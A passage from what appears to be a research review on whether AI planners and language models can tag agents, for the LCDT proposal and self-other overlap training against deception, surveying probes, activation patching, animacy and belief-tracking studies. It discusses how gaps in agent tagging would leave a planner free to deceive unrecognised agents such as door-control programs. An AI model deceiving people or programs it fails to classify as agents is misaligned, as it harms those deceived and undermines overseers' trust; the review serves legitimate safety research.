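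Designers can make either version more cautious by taking into account how many people agree. If 3 out of 100 people call something an agent, a majority vote would leave it untagged, while a rule with a threshold of 1 in 101 would tag it. This requires treating the share of people who see an agent as a rough probability that there is one. The right threshold depends on the planner's loss from each kind of error. If the loss is 20 for wrongly tagging a safety sensor and 100 for missing an agent, the threshold rises to 1 in 6, and 3% is no longer enough for a tag.

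No threshold helps when every labeller overlooks the same agent. If none of the 100 labellers recognises the programs controlling the doors as an agent, the share is zero, and LCDT leaves the planner free to deceive those programs. Imitating human judgement would probably give conservative tags for animals, for ordinary people in plain view, and for machines that move or talk as if they had goals. It would be unreliable for agents that are slow, spread over many machines, or hidden inside a larger object, and for people whom the labellers' own society treats as things.

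## Whether trained models mark agents internally

Shimi and Hubinger suggested that large language models may tag agents by default, because the text they learn from is full of agents. If so, designers wouldn't need to copy human labels. Researchers can check this guess by looking inside the models.

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers called activations, which it updates through a series of layers. For these numbers to serve a planner as agent tags, they should meet three standards:

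- Readability: an entity's activations show whether it is an agent.
- Use: changing those activations changes what the model predicts the entity will do.
- Reach: the same marking covers unusual agents, such as firms, software agents and groups.

LCDT needs all three. If a model has a readable tag for a doorman but doesn't use it to predict his behaviour, cutting the links to the tag won't affect the prediction.

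### Reading activations and swapping them

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for an agent tag, they could collect activations for many sentences about doormen, dogs, doors and lamps, and label each one. They would then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that σ(*w*·*x* + *b*) is close to 1 for agents and to 0 for everything else, where *x* is the list of activations and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about agency, but the model may never use it. *General agents contain world models* warns that, because people supply the labels, it can be unclear whether the knowledge is in the model, the probe or both.

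Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. Researchers run the model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. For example, they could copy the activations for "doorman" into a sentence about a door motor. If the model then predicted that the motor would answer a question, the copied activations would have affected its prediction. The results depend heavily on which two inputs the researchers compare. In a related method called steering, researchers push the activations in a chosen direction, often one that a probe has found.

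### Animate and inanimate nouns

The research closest to agent tags is about animacy, which roughly means being alive and sentient. *When Language Models Fall in Love* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2023) tested ten models from the GPT-2, OPT and LLaMA families. The models usually gave "Naomi had cleaned a fork" a higher probability than "That book had cleaned a fork". But a model could do this just by learning that "book" rarely comes before "cleaned".

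The researchers therefore used stories in which objects behave like people. In one, a diamond tells a girl that he likes to eat erasers. In more than 90% of the stories, the larger models gave a higher probability to the adjective that suited the character, such as "foolish", than to the one that suited the object, such as "valuable". Without the story, they favoured the adjective that suited the object.

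A single verb was sometimes enough to make a model predict that an object would act like a person. In a set of 10,000 short openings, the most likely next word after "The kilt commented and started to" was "walk", but after "The telephone sighed and began to" it was still "ring". On average, adding a verb like "commented" or "sighed" moved every model's predictions closer to those for a human.

So the models don't just look up each noun in a fixed list of living things. A planner could benefit from this flexibility, but it could also treat too many things as agents, since people write that an engine is stubborn or a storm is angry. Hanna and colleagues caution that the models may have relied on nearby words without any internal concept of animacy. Their experiments measured only the models' outputs, so they can't show whether the activations contain a tag.

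In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) examined the internals of four models: GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They used pairs of openings such as "The victim was examined by the", which should be followed by a person noun, and "The victim was blinded by the", which should be followed by an inanimate noun. For each opening, they compared the model's average score for 400 to 450 person nouns with its average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. A model passed a pair if it scored person nouns higher after the first opening and inanimate nouns higher after the second. The models passed 45% to 50% of 9,532 pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

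The researchers searched for a circuit, a set of internal connections that accounts for the behaviour, using only pairs that a model had passed. They ran the model on the opening that calls for a thing and patched in the circuit's connections from the run on the other opening. In Qwen, patching 1.74% of the connections restored 85% of the difference between the two openings. In the other models, this took 7% to 13% of the connections. Removing the 20 most important connections almost eliminated the effect in all four models, but removing random connections did not. This is good evidence that the models use the circuit.

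The circuits generalized less well than the full models. In one test, the researchers used openings from a different collection and replaced the nouns with names. The full models still chose the right kind of continuation 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits did so only 5% to 52% of the time. Other parts of the models must therefore help make the distinction.

The circuits also predict a kind of noun rather than tag an entity. The model's earliest activations already distinguish the two kinds of verb, and later layers turn this distinction into a preference for one kind of noun. In the prompt "The victim was examined by the", the examiner hasn't appeared yet and so can't be tagged. Patching changes which noun the model predicts, not what it predicts a particular person or thing will do. The animate nouns were all words for people, so the experiment can't show whether the circuits would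 treat dogs or companies as animate.

### What characters believe

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) studied whether models keep track of what each character in a story believes. In a story like the ones it used, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers trained probes on Mistral-7B to read whether a statement about the milk was true and whether Noor believed it.

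The researchers probed the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at detecting what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate.

The researchers then steered Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B and asked them what the character believed. The table shows how often each model answered correctly for both versions of a story.

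| Direction of steering | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 31% | 37% |
| random | 32% | 40% |
| "the character believes this" | 29% | 42% |
| "the character believes this, but it is false" | 58% | 38% |

A direction that a probe can use to decode a character's beliefs doesn't necessarily control the model's answers. In Mistral, steering towards "the character believes this" along such a direction had no more effect than steering at random. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model's stronger signal for what is true may have overwhelmed the belief signal.

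The combined direction clearly helped Mistral. It raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 47% to 74% when the character was mistaken, but lowered it from 73% to 63% when the character was right. The direction may have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, without making it better at telling when one was.

Larger models seem better at tracking what others know and believe. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a study of 41 open-weight models by Trott and colleagues, in which sensitivity to what characters could know increased with size. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that internal representations of beliefs also improve with size. However, representations of other people's beliefs still change when the prompt is reworded in ways that shouldn't matter. If agent tags have the same weakness, they could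 appear or disappear depending on how the doorman is described.

### How a model looks up a belief

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) works out much of the mechanism. It studies Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a different drink. The model must then say what one character believes a container holds.

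Llama-3-70B gives each character, container and drink a marker that records whether it came first or second in the story. It stores the markers for the character and the container alongside the drink that goes with them. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their markers to find the position of the right drink, then uses that position to retrieve the drink.

Patching separated the last two steps. In one story, the right answer was "coffee" and the other drink, mentioned first, was "beer". The researchers copied in activations from the end of another story, where the right answer was "tea" and was the first drink mentioned. Copying between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer". At that stage, the activations apparently encoded "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the original story. Copying after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea", because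 the model had already retrieved the drink. The pattern held across 80 stories, all of which the model had answered correctly before patching.

This is much stronger evidence that the model uses the markers than a successful probe would be. But the markers record order, and containers and drinks have them too. Marking Bob as "first character" doesn't mark him as something that chooses its actions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* suggests a similar conclusion. It attributes the difference between belief and reality to how the model routes information, with the value itself held in a shared slot.

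In both lines of work, the story and the question already identify who has beliefs. A useful control would replace the character with a camera. If someone photographs a pitcher of oat milk and then swaps the milk, the photograph is out of date in the same way as the belief of a character who missed the swap. If a model used the same mechanism for the photograph as for the belief, that mechanism would be tracking old information, whether or not an agent held it.

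### Firms, programs and groups

These experiments cover people in stories, words for people, and objects that a story brings to life, so they provide little evidence of reach. To meet all three standards, researchers could train a probe on people, animals and ordinary objects, then apply it without further training to a company, a program that bids in auctions and a committee. They should also test it on things that are easy to mistake for agents, such as a motorised door or the company's office building.

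Text often uses the same verbs for people and firms, as in "the company announced", so a probe might respond to the verb rather than the company. Test sentences like "The ___ opened the door" would control for this by giving every entity the same verb.

To test whether the model uses the marker, the researchers could patch the activations for "doorman" into a sentence about the motor, then ask the model what would happen if somebody falsely shouted "fire". If the model predicted that the motor would respond to the meaning of the shout, the activations would contain something close to what LCDT needs. If it predicted only that the motor would have a name and a uniform, they would contain a marker for people.

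### Other players and moving shapes

Models that learn from games or video raise the same question. ToMnet, a system by Rabinowitz and colleagues, learned to model other agents from records of their behaviour. Its designers supplied those records, so it didn't have to find the agents first. Systems that learn to play multiplayer games can also benefit from representing other players' habits and plans, but the game software often puts each player in a fixed part of the input. If a probe can read another player's plan from such a system, that shows the system models the player, but not that it worked out which parts of the game were players.

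*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) applied belief probes to LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video and text. Many of the model's attention heads revealed what the protagonist believed. Some of these heads, including head 15 in layer 28, also revealed what an all-knowing observer would believe. These probes, too, learned from labels that already identified the protagonist.

New animations in the style of Heider and Simmel's film seem a better test, because their shapes would have no faces and nobody would say which of them are characters. The original film is less suitable because a vision-language model was probably trained on many descriptions of it. If the model describes the large triangle as a bully, it may be repeating what psychologists have written. The new animations would be especially useful if some showed the same shapes moving at the same speeds without chasing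 anything. Researchers could then patch activations from a chasing triangle into those for an aimless one, and check whether the model now predicts that the aimless triangle will follow the other shape round a corner.

### Recovering a world model from choices

*General agents contain world models* describes a method for recovering a world model using only a system's choices, not its activations. The system must accept goals made up of several steps and achieve each goal with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability, where δ is zero for a perfect system.

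The method asks the system to choose between two goals. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often pushing opens the door. They offer the robot the following choice for some number *k*:

- Press the left button, then push 100 times, with the door opening at most *k* times.
- Press the right button, then push 100 times, with the door opening more than *k* times.

If a push works 30% of the time, a perfect robot presses the right button for every *k* up to 29 and the left button from 30 onwards. The point where it switches reveals the probability. Repeating this for other states and actions produces a complete table of these probabilities, called a transition model.

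The error has a limit. If P is the true probability, P̂ is the estimate and *n* is the largest number of steps in the goals that the system can handle, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a push works 30% of the time, the estimate from a perfect system that can handle 101 steps is within 6.5 percentage points of that figure. If δ is 0.5, the limit is 9.2 points. But a system that pursues goals only for the next step can choose perfectly without its choices providing any information about these probabilities.

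The researchers also tried a simplified version of the method on systems trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The systems failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the systems learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the theorem to systems that choose partly at random. The proof requires δ to be less than ½, because a system with δ = ½ could press either button with equal probability every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. When δ is below ½, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. For systems that don't choose at random, the paper also gives a method that needs far fewer kinds of goals and has an error proportional to (log *n*)/*n*.

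The theorem extends to partly hidden environments, even ones where every state looks the same to the system, but only because the goals refer to the true states. The system can achieve a goal without ever observing that it has done so. If the goals referred only to what the system observes, it could act optimally without knowing how the hidden world works. An outsider who wanted to use the theorem to learn about a person's hidden intentions would therefore have to include those intentions in the goals, and so would already need a variable for them.

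### Why the recovered model has no agent tags

A transition model lists only what follows each state and action, so, like the equations for the door graph, it doesn't separate agents from things. It doesn't even determine the direction of every causal arrow. *General agents contain world models* gives the example of two variables within the same state, one of which affects the other. The transition probabilities are almost always compatible with an arrow in either direction. If each state records both whether the person is pulling the handle and whether the door is moving, the model may predict both perfectly without showing which causes the other.

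Rare events are another problem. If an event happens 1% of the time, the error in the recovered model can be as large as 1.4 percentage points, even for a perfect system that can handle 101 steps, so the model might put the event's probability at zero. Kenton and colleagues' test for agents depends on how people respond to unusual changes, and a system can perform very well without learning much about such changes.

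The theorem also shows only that the policy contains this information. Like a probe, it doesn't show that the system uses the information to plan.

### Bringing self and other closer together

Self-other overlap training is a proposed way to make models less deceptive. Developers write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in whether they are about the model or someone else, such as "You want to enter the room" and "Bob wants to enter the room". They then train the model to have more similar activations for the two prompts in each pair, while trying to preserve its other abilities. The idea is that a system can deceive someone only if it represents that person's situation separately from its own.

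This requires developers to locate the representations of self and other, or at least to choose activations and prompts that isolate the difference between them. The two example prompts also differ in grammar, and one contains a name. Training could remove those differences without making the model any less able to deceive.

Probes for beliefs don't establish that a model represents itself. Zhu and colleagues interpret the model's representation of what is true in the story as the model's own belief, and contrast it with the protagonist's. But a model could mark statements as true without representing itself at all. Developers who use a probe for "true in the story" to look for the model's representation of itself may therefore find the wrong activations.

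Some differences between self and other are also worth keeping. Without steering, Mistral answered correctly in 95% of stories where the character saw the change, but in only 33% of those where the character missed it. It often answered as if the character knew everything in the story. A robot that made this mistake might not warn a visitor about a wet floor, because it would predict that the visitor already knew. To reduce deception without causing such mistakes, developers would need to make the system treat its own interests and other people's more alike, while keeping what it knows separate from what they know.

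*Artificial Empathy* tries to find agents by using a system's similarity to others. Overlap training starts with prompts in which people have already named the agents. If all the prompts are about people like Bob, the training may not reduce the model's tendency to deceive a company or a negotiating program.
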